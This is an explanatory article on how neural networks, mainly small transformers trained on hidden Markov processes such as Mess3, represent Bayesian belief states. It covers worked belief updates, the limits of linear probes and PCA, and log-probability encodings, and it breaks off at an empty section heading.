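# Non-linear belief states in neural networks, and what linear probes and PCA can miss

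## Belief states, and what it means to encode one linearly

A belief state is a probability distribution over the conditions a process might be in, given what an observer has seen of it so far. Control theory and reinforcement learning have long used the concept, because a controller has to act on incomplete readings. It entered the study of neural networks because a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence is in a similar position, receiving the items but not the mechanism that produces them. A network that predicts well may therefore hold something like a belief state in its internal activity. Researchers have mostly looked for it with linear tools, which find a quantity only when the network encodes it along straight directions. A network could also hold the same information in a curved or otherwise rearranged form, called a non-linear belief state, which a linear tool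 may distort or miss entirely.

### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

The processes in this research are mostly hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM has a set of hidden states and a vocabulary of tokens. At each step it moves at random to a next state, possibly the same one, and emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes an HMM with one matrix per token. Entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j.

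A process with two states, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It then emits a token that depends on the resulting state. A emits token 1 with probability 0.8 and B emits it with probability 0.2; otherwise the token is 0. The probability of staying in A and emitting a 1 is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The first two columns of numbers below make up T(1), and the last two make up T(0).

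| | to A, token 1 | to B, token 1 | to A, token 0 | to B, token 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| from B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Write the belief as a row b = (probability of A, probability of B). When token x arrives, the new belief is

b′ = bT(x) / (bT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The product bT(x) gives, for each state, the probability that the process arrived there while emitting x. The denominator adds these numbers up, and their sum is the probability the observer should have given to x beforehand. Dividing by it restores a total of one. This is Bayes' rule in matrix form.

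If the belief starts at b = (0.5, 0.5) and the first token is a 1, the product is (0.40, 0.10), the sum is 0.50, and the belief in A becomes 0.8. A second 1 gives (0.592, 0.052), with sum 0.644, and the belief in A rises to about 0.919. Before this second token arrives, the process may have switched states, which lowers the belief in A from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The token then multiplies 0.74 by 0.8 and 0.26 by 0.2, and rescaling gives 0.919. Because the process can switch at every step, even an endless run of 1s leaves the belief in A at about 0.964. The belief also depends on the order of the tokens and not just their counts, since a 1 followed by a 0 gives a belief in A of 0.416, while a 0 followed by a 1 gives 0.584.

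With two states, the belief is a point on a line segment between certainty of B and certainty of A. With three states, it is a point in a triangle. The set of all distributions over a fixed list of states is called the simplex, and it has one dimension fewer than there are states because the probabilities must add up to one. A particular process can reach only some of these points. The running example has two possible beliefs after one token, four after two and eight after three. Jurgens and Crutchfield note in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) that the full set of reachable beliefs is generally infinite, even when the HMM has few states.

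### Why the belief is enough

The same matrices give the probability of any string of tokens. From a starting belief b₀, the string x₁, x₂, …, xₙ has probability b₀T(x₁)T(x₂)…T(xₙ)**1**. Now cut a string into a past h and a future f, and write T(h) and T(f) for the products of the matrices along each. The probability of the future given the past is

P(f | h) = b₀T(h)T(f)**1** / (b₀T(h)**1**) = bT(f)**1**

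where b is the belief after h. The past has dropped out of the right-hand side except through b. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same future, token for token, however different they look, and an observer who keeps b can throw the history away. The update needs no history either. As Riechers explained in an interview with Filan, in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, the world supplies the randomness by choosing which token arrives, and once it has arrived there is exactly one belief to move to.

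Shai and colleagues argue that a network trained only to predict the next token must still distinguish beliefs that imply different futures, even when those beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. Otherwise it can't reach the lowest possible prediction error. The distinction has to be present somewhere in the network, though not necessarily in its last layer. The running example has no such beliefs, because the probability that the next token is a 1 equals 0.26 + 0.48 × (belief in A), so either number gives the other. Shai and colleagues use a process that does, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who has seen nothing expects 0 and 1 equally. So does an observer who has just seen 1 and then 0, who can infer that the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. But the first observer should give the continuation 00 a probability of one sixth,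 while for the second it is impossible. A predictor that merged the two beliefs would predict the next token just as well, but would do worse on the token after it.

The belief state depends on which HMM is used to model the process. *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (Riechers, 2023) points out that infinitely many HMMs generate any given process, and that some are redundant. Suppose we split state A into two copies with identical behaviour. The belief would then have a third coordinate, but the division of probability between the copies would not affect any prediction, so training would not reward a network for learning it. A researcher who searched for that division would find nothing, and should draw no conclusion from its absence. The sensible target is therefore the belief over the states of an HMM without such duplicates.

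### The belief before a token and the belief after it

In the worked example, 0.74 is the belief just before the second token and 0.919 is the belief just after it. Papers differ in which of the two they write as b. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses the posterior over the state that emitted the latest token, before the process moves again, which gives 0.8 and then 0.919 in the running example. If the two-state process emitted its token first and moved afterwards, the matrices would be different, and the same update formula would give 0.74 and then 0.835.

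Applying the transition probabilities once turns one of those series into the other: 0.8 becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, and 0.919 becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.919 ≈ 0.835. Because this step only multiplies by a constant and adds another, a linear method that can recover one series can recover the other, so it makes little difference which one we use.

At position t, a network has already read token t and is about to predict token t + 1, so the right target is the belief after token t. It is easy to use the belief before token t by mistake. Updating that belief takes a division, and the result depends on the token: 0.5 becomes 0.8 after a 1 and 0.2 after a 0, while 0.74 becomes 0.919 after a 1 and 0.416 after a 0. Even if the network held the after-token belief in perfectly linear form, a researcher who used the before-token belief would see misfit and curvature that came entirely from the misalignment.

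### What goes into a probe, and what goes into PCA

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. The vector starts as a code for the token. Each layer reads from it and adds its output, first through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then through a small network that works on one position at a time. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes the residual stream as carrying all of the transformer's working memory. An activation, written a, is the value of this vector at one layer and position. In the small transformers that Shai and colleagues studied, it is a list of 64 numbers.

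To fit a linear probe, a researcher records the activation a and computes the exact belief b from the known HMM for each of many token sequences. Regression then finds the matrix W and offset c that make Wa + c as close to b as possible, usually in mean squared error. With three states and 64 activation dimensions, W has 192 entries. The fitted probe gives a predicted belief for every sequence, and a common score is R², the share of the variance in b that the predictions account for. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses a probe of the same form, with a penalty on large weights, to read an eight-state belief out of a language model.

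Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the activations, not the beliefs. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on, and gives the amount of variance along each. Researchers plot the activations along the first two or three directions, and may then colour the points by belief, or they count how many directions it takes to cover most of the variance, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) does.

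So PCA and a linear probe can give different results on the same activations. Emneby and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares probe gives each principal direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. A direction in which the activations vary little can therefore dominate the probe if that variation correlates with the belief, yet rank too low among the principal components to be plotted. If most of the variance comes from something else, such as the token's position in the sequence, PCA will show that first. A belief shape found by PCA is in one respect stronger evidence than one found by a probe, because PCA isn't fitted to the beliefs, but its absence from PCA is only weak evidence that the network doesn't encode it. Neither method shows whether the network *uses* what the researcher has found, which takes interventions to settle.

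### Linear and non-linear encoding

A belief is linearly encoded at a site (a layer, or a stage within a layer) if a single affine map recovers it from the activation there on every input. It is non-linearly encoded if the activation determines it but no single affine map recovers it on every input.

Suppose a network stored the square of the belief in A as a single number. Beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would appear as 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. Taking the square root recovers the belief exactly, but a straight line that gets the two outer values right gives 0.41 for the middle one instead of 0.5. This error is easy to miss, because the best straight line still reaches an R² of about 0.94 when beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the network also stored the belief itself as a second number, the encoding would count as linear, since a linear probe could ignore the square.

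Whether a network appears to encode a feature linearly can depend on how the feature is defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The player about to move alternates between black and white, so an affine map can convert ownership to colour on one player's turns, but no single affine map works for both players' turns. Lee and colleagues conclude that calling a representation linear has a definite meaning only relative to a model, a location, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

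"Linear" also has two senses that are easy to confuse. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation is a sum of fixed vectors scaled by the feature values, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can read each value back. A probe tests accessibility, which a network that crowds many features into few neurons can lack even if it represents them linearly. If at most k of m features are active at a time, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons suffice for a non-linear decoder, whereas a linear decoder needs a number that grows almost as fast as the square of k.

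The theory of prediction requires neither. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief state" for any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. The square of the belief in A meets that definition, and so does any other reversible rewriting, including the logarithms that turn the update's multiplications into additions. To predict optimally, a network must keep the information in the belief, but it can lay that information out in different ways. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly solves random-random-XOR, a process that generates two random bits and then a third indicating whether they differ. That transformer does not represent the belief linearly. They take this as a reason to regard the linear layouts in trained networks as an empirical discovery,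 and that seems right.

### What a failed linear probe leaves open

One possible explanation for a poor linear fit at some site is that the network encodes the belief there non-linearly. If so, a more flexible probe on the same activations should recover it.

The belief may also be encoded somewhere other than the layer being probed. In transformers trained on random-random-XOR, Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief well from any single layer, but they could from all layers concatenated. Piotrowski and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, an HMM whose beliefs form a fractal in a triangle. They found the expected fractal at the end of the layer, but a different one halfway through, after attention.

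The remaining possibility is that the network never computes the belief. A transformer can use attention to look up past tokens whenever it needs them, so, as Teoh and colleagues stress, training on the next token alone does not guarantee that the final activation summarizes the past. This case is hard to tell from non-linear encoding because the tokens determine the belief. A network that merely copied them forward would meet the definition of non-linear encoding, and a flexible enough probe would do the Bayesian arithmetic itself. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this the readout fallacy. They re-examined small networks that had been reported to learn posteriors and concluded that the hidden layers mostly recoded their inputs.

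Short sequences and small processes can considerably inflate even a linear probe's score. In the running example, if the last two tokens after an even start are each written as 0 or 1, the belief in A is exactly 0.081 + 0.335 × (first token) + 0.503 × (second token). A linear probe would therefore score perfectly on a network that only copied those two tokens. With three tokens, the best affine formula is off by about 0.05 on each of the eight sequences, but R² is still about 0.97 if the sequences are weighted equally.

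Anyone trying to read or change a model's internals needs to know which case holds. If the belief is at another site, moving the probe is enough. If it is non-linear, a more flexible probe can read it, but steering, the usual way of altering it, may not work. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activation, which assumes that a given change in the belief corresponds to the same shift everywhere in activation space. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much more a small non-linear network can extract from a layer than a linear readout can, and treats a large gap as a sign that steering there will probably fail even though the information is present. If the network never forms the belief, a monitor built on a flexible probe would report the probe's own inference from the tokens, which could be correct on every test sequence without helping to predict how the network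 will behave.

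## What linear regression recovered from transformers trained on Mess3

In the best-known search for a belief state inside a network, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on the Mess3 process and recovered the belief state from its activations with ordinary linear regression. Much of the later work either repeats that fit on other networks and processes or examines what the fit means.

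### The process

Mess3 is a three-state relative of the two-state example above. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits one of three tokens, A, B or C. Each state has a token of its own, which it emits with probability 0.85, and it emits each of the other two with probability 0.075. These are the entries of T(A), the matrix for token A, which belongs to state 1:

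| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The matrices for B and C follow the same pattern with the states exchanged. An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one third. Seeing an A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Seeing a second A then changes it to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while seeing a B instead changes it to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

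The fractal comes from repeating this update. The update for token A shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller one, shifted toward the corner for state 1. The updates for B and C do the same toward the other two corners, and the three smaller triangles overlap. At the next token, the updates shrink that whole figure toward each corner again. After many tokens, the reachable beliefs form a pattern made of smaller, somewhat distorted copies of itself. This makes Mess3 a demanding test, because a network is unlikely to arrange its activations in such a pattern by accident.

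### The network and the fit

The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a window of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues trained it on freshly generated Mess3 sequences with the usual objective of predicting the next token. It never received the hidden states, the matrices or the beliefs.

They then ran every possible input through the trained network. With three tokens and ten positions, there are 88,572 distinct histories. For each one, they recorded the activation at the end of the last layer and computed the exact belief. They fitted a linear probe with 195 parameters to predict the beliefs from the activations. Since the beliefs lie in a triangle, the probe uses only a two-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional activation space.

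Shai and colleagues then plotted each history as a dot in a triangle, at the position the map predicted. They coloured each dot by the true belief, using the three probabilities as amounts of red, green and blue. The dots formed the fractal, with the colours in the right places.

### The controls

Shai and colleagues repeated the fit at checkpoints throughout training to test whether any network with this architecture would produce the same pattern, even untrained. The fractal triangle emerged gradually, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved, so the architecture and initial weights can't account for it.

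Overfitting is another possibility. Shai and colleagues fitted the map on a random 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, repeating this 1,000 times, and the error stayed about the same. Overfitting was not very likely to begin with, because the map has 195 parameters and was fitted on about 17,700 histories. The test is also lenient, because any ten-token history shares its last eight tokens with eight others, and their beliefs usually differ very little. Most of the held-out histories therefore had nearly the same belief as one of the fitted histories.

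A third worry is that a cloud of points in 64 dimensions has so many projections that almost any shape can be found among them. To check this, Shai and colleagues kept the same set of beliefs but assigned them to the histories at random. The targets still formed the fractal, but the regression now mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations contain no information about the assigned beliefs.

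They also fitted the map after the final layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector by its own spread just before the network computes its output. This step divides by a different number for each input, so it can disrupt a linear layout, but here the layout stayed linear. Emneby and colleagues later refitted the map at this point in the same network, using all histories of up to eight tokens, and got a mean squared error of just under 0.0001, or a typical miss of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Placing every dot at the centre of the triangle would have given a mean squared error more than a thousand times larger.

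A network that had learned in training only to copy its recent tokens forward could also pass all of these checks. The size of the error is better evidence against copying. Across the 27 possible three-token histories of Mess3, weighted equally, the best affine function of the raw tokens reaches an R² of about 0.94, but its mean squared error is about 0.0065 per coordinate. That is dozens of times the error of the refitted map, which covered histories of up to eight tokens. Copying alone probably couldn't produce an error as small as the refitted map's, so it is more likely that the network had carried out most of the belief update by its last layer.

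### What the authors claimed and what they left open

Shai and colleagues concluded that transformers trained on data generated by a hidden structure learn to represent the geometry of the belief states. They did not claim that the training objective requires this representation to be linear, and they acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network uses the recovered representation to update its beliefs.

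Regression on Mess3 alone also can't distinguish a belief about hidden states from a forecast of the next token. The probability that the next token is an A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1), and the same holds for B and C with their own states. An affine map therefore turns the belief into the next-token probabilities and back, so a linear probe would fit both equally well. The random-random-XOR process, which Shai and colleagues also studied, does not have this problem.

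The experiments were also small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that for a board game or natural language, the simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold the belief only in compressed form. Results on Mess3 can't show what that form would be.

### Recurrent networks

The theory gives a firmer prediction for recurrent networks than for transformers. A recurrent network reads one token at a time, keeps a vector of fixed size, and cannot look back at earlier tokens. If it predicts as well as possible, that vector must contain all the information from past tokens that helps predict future ones. Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that the same is true of a transformer's layers at a given position, taken together. Keenan Pepper reported belief geometry in recurrent networks in a June 2024 hackathon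 submission.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) made a more systematic comparison of a transformer and three recurrent networks: a plain one, a GRU and an LSTM. The GRU and LSTM add learned gates that control what the hidden vector keeps. Every network had four layers of width 64 and was trained on eight-token sequences. On Mess3, an affine map recovered the fractal from each of the four networks.

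Their linear map used all four layers together, 256 numbers instead of the 64 in the 2024 fit, and gave common histories more weight than rare ones. In the networks they examined layer by layer, the error was lower in later layers and lowest with all layers combined. The result shows that the belief can be recovered linearly from the network as a whole, which is a weaker claim than finding it at one site.

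### Processes that no finite HMM can generate

The other three processes in the comparison have no finite HMM, but they do have a compact description that uses the same update formula, b′ = bT(x) / (bT(x)**1**), without requiring b and the matrices to contain probabilities. The matrices may have negative entries, and b may be any vector, as long as every string of tokens still gets a valid probability. The column **1** is replaced by a fixed column that makes the probabilities sum to one. Some of these descriptions match the mathematics of a small quantum system, and others are more general. The data are ordinary token sequences in every case, and no quantum hardware is involved.

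The Bloch Walk process, which has four tokens, shows how this works. Its belief is a row (1, u, v), where u and v locate a point in a disc of radius one. Token 0 turns this row into

(0.25 + 0.069v, −0.240u, 0.069 + 0.25v)

and dividing by the first entry, which is the probability of the token, gives the new belief. The factor −0.240 could not be a transition probability. From the centre of the disc, token 0 moves the point to (0, 0.275). Token 2 follows the same rule with u and v exchanged, so if it comes next, the point moves to (0.275, −0.264). The second token has pushed u up and flipped the sign of v. In the quantum description, the disc is a slice through the set of possible states of one qubit, the smallest quantum memory. Every point on its rim is a state of full certainty, where an HMM has only the corners of its simplex.

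One affine map per network was again enough to recover the beliefs. To check whether the recovered beliefs were arranged correctly, Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of them with the angles between the true ones. For comparison, they used a model that predicts from only the last three tokens. The R² values for the transformer and the LSTM were as follows.

| Process | Smallest description | Angles in that description | Angles in the three-token model |
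|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | three-state HMM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | one qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | three-dimensional, not quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

For Bloch Walk, they also followed the transformer and the LSTM through training. The regression error fell by more than 80% from its untrained level, with most of the drop in the first 20 to 40 epochs. The fourth process, FRDN, has only two tokens, but its belief has three free coordinates, so the next-token probabilities can't determine the belief and the ambiguity of Mess3 does not arise. All four architectures recovered the FRDN geometry too. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* (ICML 2026) reports that a single affine map also decoded the belief in each of the four architectures for one HMM, one quantum process and one more general process.

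Once three tokens have arrived, the three-token model's state is known with certainty, so its beliefs amount to a lookup table of recent tokens. Given the poor scores in the last column, the networks evidently represented something else. But the comparison is between two targets for a linear map, so it doesn't test whether the networks also represented the disc in a nonlinear form, or used it in that form.

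Riechers and colleagues call the geometry universal across architectures, but *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) gives a reason to read that claim narrowly. It studies networks that predict the steps of a walker on a grid, where the best prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to a target and the time left. In the transformers, the first attention block extracted these two quantities and later layers converted them into next-step probabilities. Recurrent networks reached the same loss without isolating them as a separate stage. Two architectures can therefore predict equally well but differ in where, or whether, they isolate the underlying state.

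### A mixture of two Mess3 processes

Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, trained a transformer on a mixture of two Mess3 processes with different parameters. Each sequence came from just one of them, chosen at the start. A good predictor has to work out both which process is active and what state that process is in. The two processes have six hidden states in total, so the belief has five free dimensions, while the next-token distribution has two. A linear map from the activations recovered the beliefs on held-out sequences with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network.

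Ray and colleagues describe a non-linear alternative for this experiment in a footnote. Let w be the probability that the first process is active, and c the belief over its three states given that it is active. The full belief contains the product wc. A network could instead store w and c separately, which would preserve the same information in the same number of dimensions, but no affine map turns w and c into their product. As a rough guide, if w and a single coordinate of c were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best affine approximation of their product would have an R² of only 0.86. The observed 0.985 therefore favours a linear representation of the full belief, though the network could also store w and c separately.

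Ray and colleagues add that the predicted geometry appears most cleanly when training starts from small weights. They suggest that small weights may lead the network to learn new features instead of relying on those it started with. If so, linearity depends partly on the training setup and not only on the data.

### Whether the map gives the network's own coordinates

These experiments show that a good affine map from activations to beliefs exists for a handful of small processes and several kinds of network, but not that the network itself works in the coordinates the map produces. An affine map can stretch, shear and shrink, so a belief triangle that was a thousand times longer in one direction than another in the activations would give the same R². Riechers and colleagues measured their angles after applying the fitted map, so their near-perfect scores describe the map's output rather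 than the raw activations. The distinction matters in practice, because the network's output barely moved when Emneby and colleagues changed the activation along the directions of their refitted Mess3 probe.

PCA gives stronger evidence than regression here because it is not fitted to beliefs. Simplex, the research organisation behind most of these experiments, stresses that it used only PCA to produce its pictures of the Mess3 transformer studied by Piotrowski and colleagues. In that network, the belief geometry accounts for much of the variation in the activations, so it is not just a weak signal amplified by regression. This makes it more plausible that the network uses the belief in roughly this form, but does not prove it.

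A linear probe can fit a belief exactly even when the network stores only non-linear functions of it. Suppose a network tracks two states, with p as its probability for the first, and stores the numbers p² and p(1 − p). These always add up to p. At p = 0.8, for example, they are 0.64 and 0.16. A linear probe would recover the belief perfectly by adding them, so the encoding would count as linear by the definition used here. Later layers might still read the two numbers separately and never compute their sum.

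## Beliefs stored as log-probabilities

A theoretical argument supports the close linear fits on Mess3, since every prediction an observer can make from a belief is a linear function of that belief. But a transformer uses an exponential to turn its last activation into predictions, which suits log-probabilities better than probabilities. Logarithms also turn the multiplications in Bayes' rule into additions, and each layer updates the residual stream by addition. A network might therefore hold its belief in log-probability coordinates, meaning the logarithm of each probability up to a shared constant. On Mess3 this would lower a linear probe's R² by only a few hundredths.

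### Predictions are linear in the belief

The formula for the probability of a future, bT(f)**1**, already has this property. It is a weighted sum of the entries of b, where the weight for each state is the probability of that future starting from that state. These weights don't depend on the history.

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) prove this for poker, where the hidden state includes the cards a player can't see. They conclude that if a transformer holds its belief state in the residual stream, a probe for its predictions should be linear in the activations.

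The proof is sound, but it shows that predictions are linear in the belief, whereas a linear probe tests whether the belief is linear in the activation. If a network stored the square of the belief, its predictions would still be linear in the belief, but the belief would not be linear in the activation. The conclusion therefore also assumes that the network stores an affine copy of b. Kamel and colleagues state this condition at one point, but a probing experiment is supposed to test whether it holds.

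Kamel and colleagues give a toy example in which an observer watches tosses of one of two biased coins and tries to work out which coin it is. They suppose that the residual stream holds the log-likelihood ratio η, the logarithm of how many times more likely the tosses are under the first coin than under the second. Each toss adds one fixed amount to η for heads and another for tails, and a linear probe can recover η. But if both coins were equally likely at the start, the observer's belief that it is the first coin is 1/(1 + e^−η), which no affine map can compute from η.

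They also treat the network's output scores for the next toss as linear in η, which can't be right for an optimal predictor. Suppose the coins land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2. As evidence for the first coin grows, the probability of heads should approach 0.8, but a score linear in η would push it to 1. An optimal predictor therefore needs a non-linear step between η and the output.

The poker experiments don't resolve the matter. The quantity closest to a belief was equity, a player's chance of winning given what that player can see. Kamel and colleagues predicted it with a small non-linear network rather than a linear probe, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated values. They did compare the two kinds of probe on hand rank (a pair, two pairs and so on), where the linear probe was right about 80% of the time and the non-linear one about 98%. But the visible cards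 determine the rank, so it involves no uncertainty.

### What the softmax requires of the last layer

A transformer predicts the next token in two steps. It multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total. With u(y) for the vector that belongs to token y and c(y) for a fixed offset, the probability of token y is

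exp(u(y)·a + c(y)) / Z

where Z is the total over all tokens. Here a is the activation after the final layer normalisation.

Let E be the matrix whose rows give the next-token probabilities from each hidden state. In the two-state example, its rows are (0.74, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.74). The optimal next-token distribution is bE. If the network predicts optimally, taking logarithms gives

u(y)·a + c(y) = log (bE)(y) + log Z

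for every token y. The term log Z is the same for all tokens, so log(bE) is affine in the activation, up to a shared constant. Subtracting one token's equation from another's removes the constant. The log-ratio of any two next-token probabilities must therefore be exactly an affine function of a. In the two-state example, that log-ratio is

log((0.26 + 0.48b) / (0.74 − 0.48b))

with b as the belief in A, and this is not an affine function of b.

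The output layer needs log(bE), the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, whereas Bayes' rule becomes additive in log b, the logarithms of the belief itself. Neither is an affine function of the other or of b.

The network could still hold a linear copy of b, because the three tokens of Mess3 fix only two directions in a 64-dimensional activation and b could occupy two others. But if the predictions are exactly optimal, the two directions that the output layer reads can't carry b itself.

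Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that if two models give the same next-token distribution for every input, an invertible linear map connects the parts of their final representations that affect the output. The models may otherwise differ, including in size. Some linear properties therefore hold either in all models that give the same distributions or in none of them.

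For Mess3, the theorem means that every optimal predictor has the same effective final representation, log(bE), up to a linear map, regardless of its initial weights. An exact linear copy of b in the last layer would have to lie at least partly in directions that don't affect the output. Nothing uses such a copy at the last layer, but it could remain from earlier layers, where later positions can use b. This is possible because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what earlier layers wrote.

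### The belief update in log-odds

With two states, the log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)), represents the whole belief as a single number. It is zero at even odds and grows without limit as b approaches 1. In the running example, a 1 is four times as likely from A as from B, so each 1 adds log 4 ≈ 1.386 to the log-odds and each 0 subtracts the same amount. The table shows how the belief changes over the tokens 1, 1, 0.

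| Step | Belief in A | Log-odds of A | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0 | |
| token 1 | 0.8 | 1.386 | +1.386 |
| possible switch | 0.74 | 1.046 | −0.340 |
| token 1 | 0.919 | 2.432 | +1.386 |
| possible switch | 0.835 | 1.624 | −0.808 |
| token 0 | 0.559 | 0.238 | −1.386 |

The token updates are linear in log-odds but not in probabilities, where the same three steps change the belief by +0.3, +0.179 and −0.276. The update for a possible switch is linear in probabilities, where it always turns b into 0.1 + 0.8b. In log-odds, it turns L into log((0.9e^L + 0.1) / (0.1e^L + 0.9)), which is roughly 0.8L for small L but never exceeds log 9 ≈ 2.197, however strong the evidence was. Neither coordinate system makes both updates linear, so a network has to compute something non-linear whichever it uses.

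Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) analyze the belief update for any number of states in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. In log coordinates, the evidence term is always additive, but the transition term is linear only in special cases, such as when the state never changes or every state moves to its own fixed successor. When transitions are deterministic, they can build a linear recurrence that reproduces the log-belief exactly.

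If the transitions are only nearly deterministic, an approximate filter shrinks the old log-belief by a fixed factor and adds a multiple of the new evidence. As the chance ε of an irregular transition goes to zero, the filter's error rate in identifying the state falls in proportion to ε log(1/ε), as it does with exact Bayesian updating.

Identifying the most likely state is easier than calculating its probability, though. Suppose a network in the running example multiplied the log-odds by 0.8 at each step and then added or subtracted 1.386. After a long run of 1s, the log-odds would settle at 6.93, which gives A a probability of 0.999, but the correct probability is 0.964. The approximation would then favor B only after four 0s in a row, while the exact belief would favor B after two.

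Log coordinates also have a practical drawback. Zhao and colleagues trained agents on a small game in which the player must find its position on a ring from noisy beacons. When they gave the agents exact, unnormalised log-beliefs, the numbers drifted further and further below zero, and training became slow and erratic. Converting the same numbers to probabilities with a softmax gave the best results of any memory they tried.

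Transformers trained on Mess3 use something like the shrink-and-add rule. Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention adds one correction for each past token, and that the corrections shrink by a factor of about 1 − 3x for each step back, where x is the probability of moving to each other state. They derived this rule in probability coordinates, but because Mess3 is so symmetrical, log-beliefs would give the same sum apart from its overall size, which neither PCA nor a linear probe can detect. In both coordinate systems, an A pushes the belief toward the corner for state 1 and equally away from the other two. When the belief is close to even, the transition step also shrinks a log-belief by the same factor. After attention, the feed-forward stage warps the sum non-linearly into the final belief shape, a step that either coordinate system would require.

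### Why a high R² does not settle it

Suppose a network stores only the log-odds of a probability, and a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the probability itself. If the probability is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the probe reaches an R² of about 0.993, with a typical error of 0.02. Over a range from 0.01 to 0.99, R² is still about 0.953. At the ends of this wider range the probe gives impossible values, such as 1.27 where the true probability is 0.99, but relatively few points lie there, so they lower R² only slightly.

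Mess3 is an especially easy case for a linear probe, because the probability of any next token always lies between about 0.11 and 0.77, a range in which the logarithm curves only a little. Across all three-token histories, weighted by how often they occur, the best affine map from log(bE) to b has an R² of about 0.993, and the best one from log b has an R² of about 0.964. A linear probe on a network that stored only log(bE) or only log b would still recover a recognisable fractal triangle, with some bending that would be hard to spot by eye.

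The size of the error is more informative. For the same histories, log(bE) alone would leave a mean squared error of about 0.0012 per coordinate, and log b alone about 0.006. Two-token histories give nearly the same figure for log(bE), so the error doesn't seem to depend much on history length. The probe that Emneby and colleagues refitted after the final normalisation had an error of just under 0.0001, so the activation there must contain more than the log-ratios needed for the output. This rules out the simplest logarithmic layout, but it doesn't prove that the network stores b itself, because several curved functions of the belief can add up to a nearly linear one, and 64 dimensions leave room for many of them.

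Results from very long training runs hint that the activations don't quite end up at b. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as in the original experiment. The error of a linear probe on the final activations fell throughout, roughly as a power of the number of steps. But when Farrugia-Roberts continued one run to 100 million steps, the error rose and then began to level off.

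Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the activations may pass close to the exact belief while converging on a nearby representation that a finite transformer can express. A simple model of that process reproduces the general shape of the curve but not its values. The softmax requires log(bE), which could be part of the explanation, though this is speculative. Farrugia-Roberts measured the error only against b, in a single long run. Fitting the same checkpoints to log(bE) would show whether the error against log(bE) kept falling.

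### Processes that would separate the layouts

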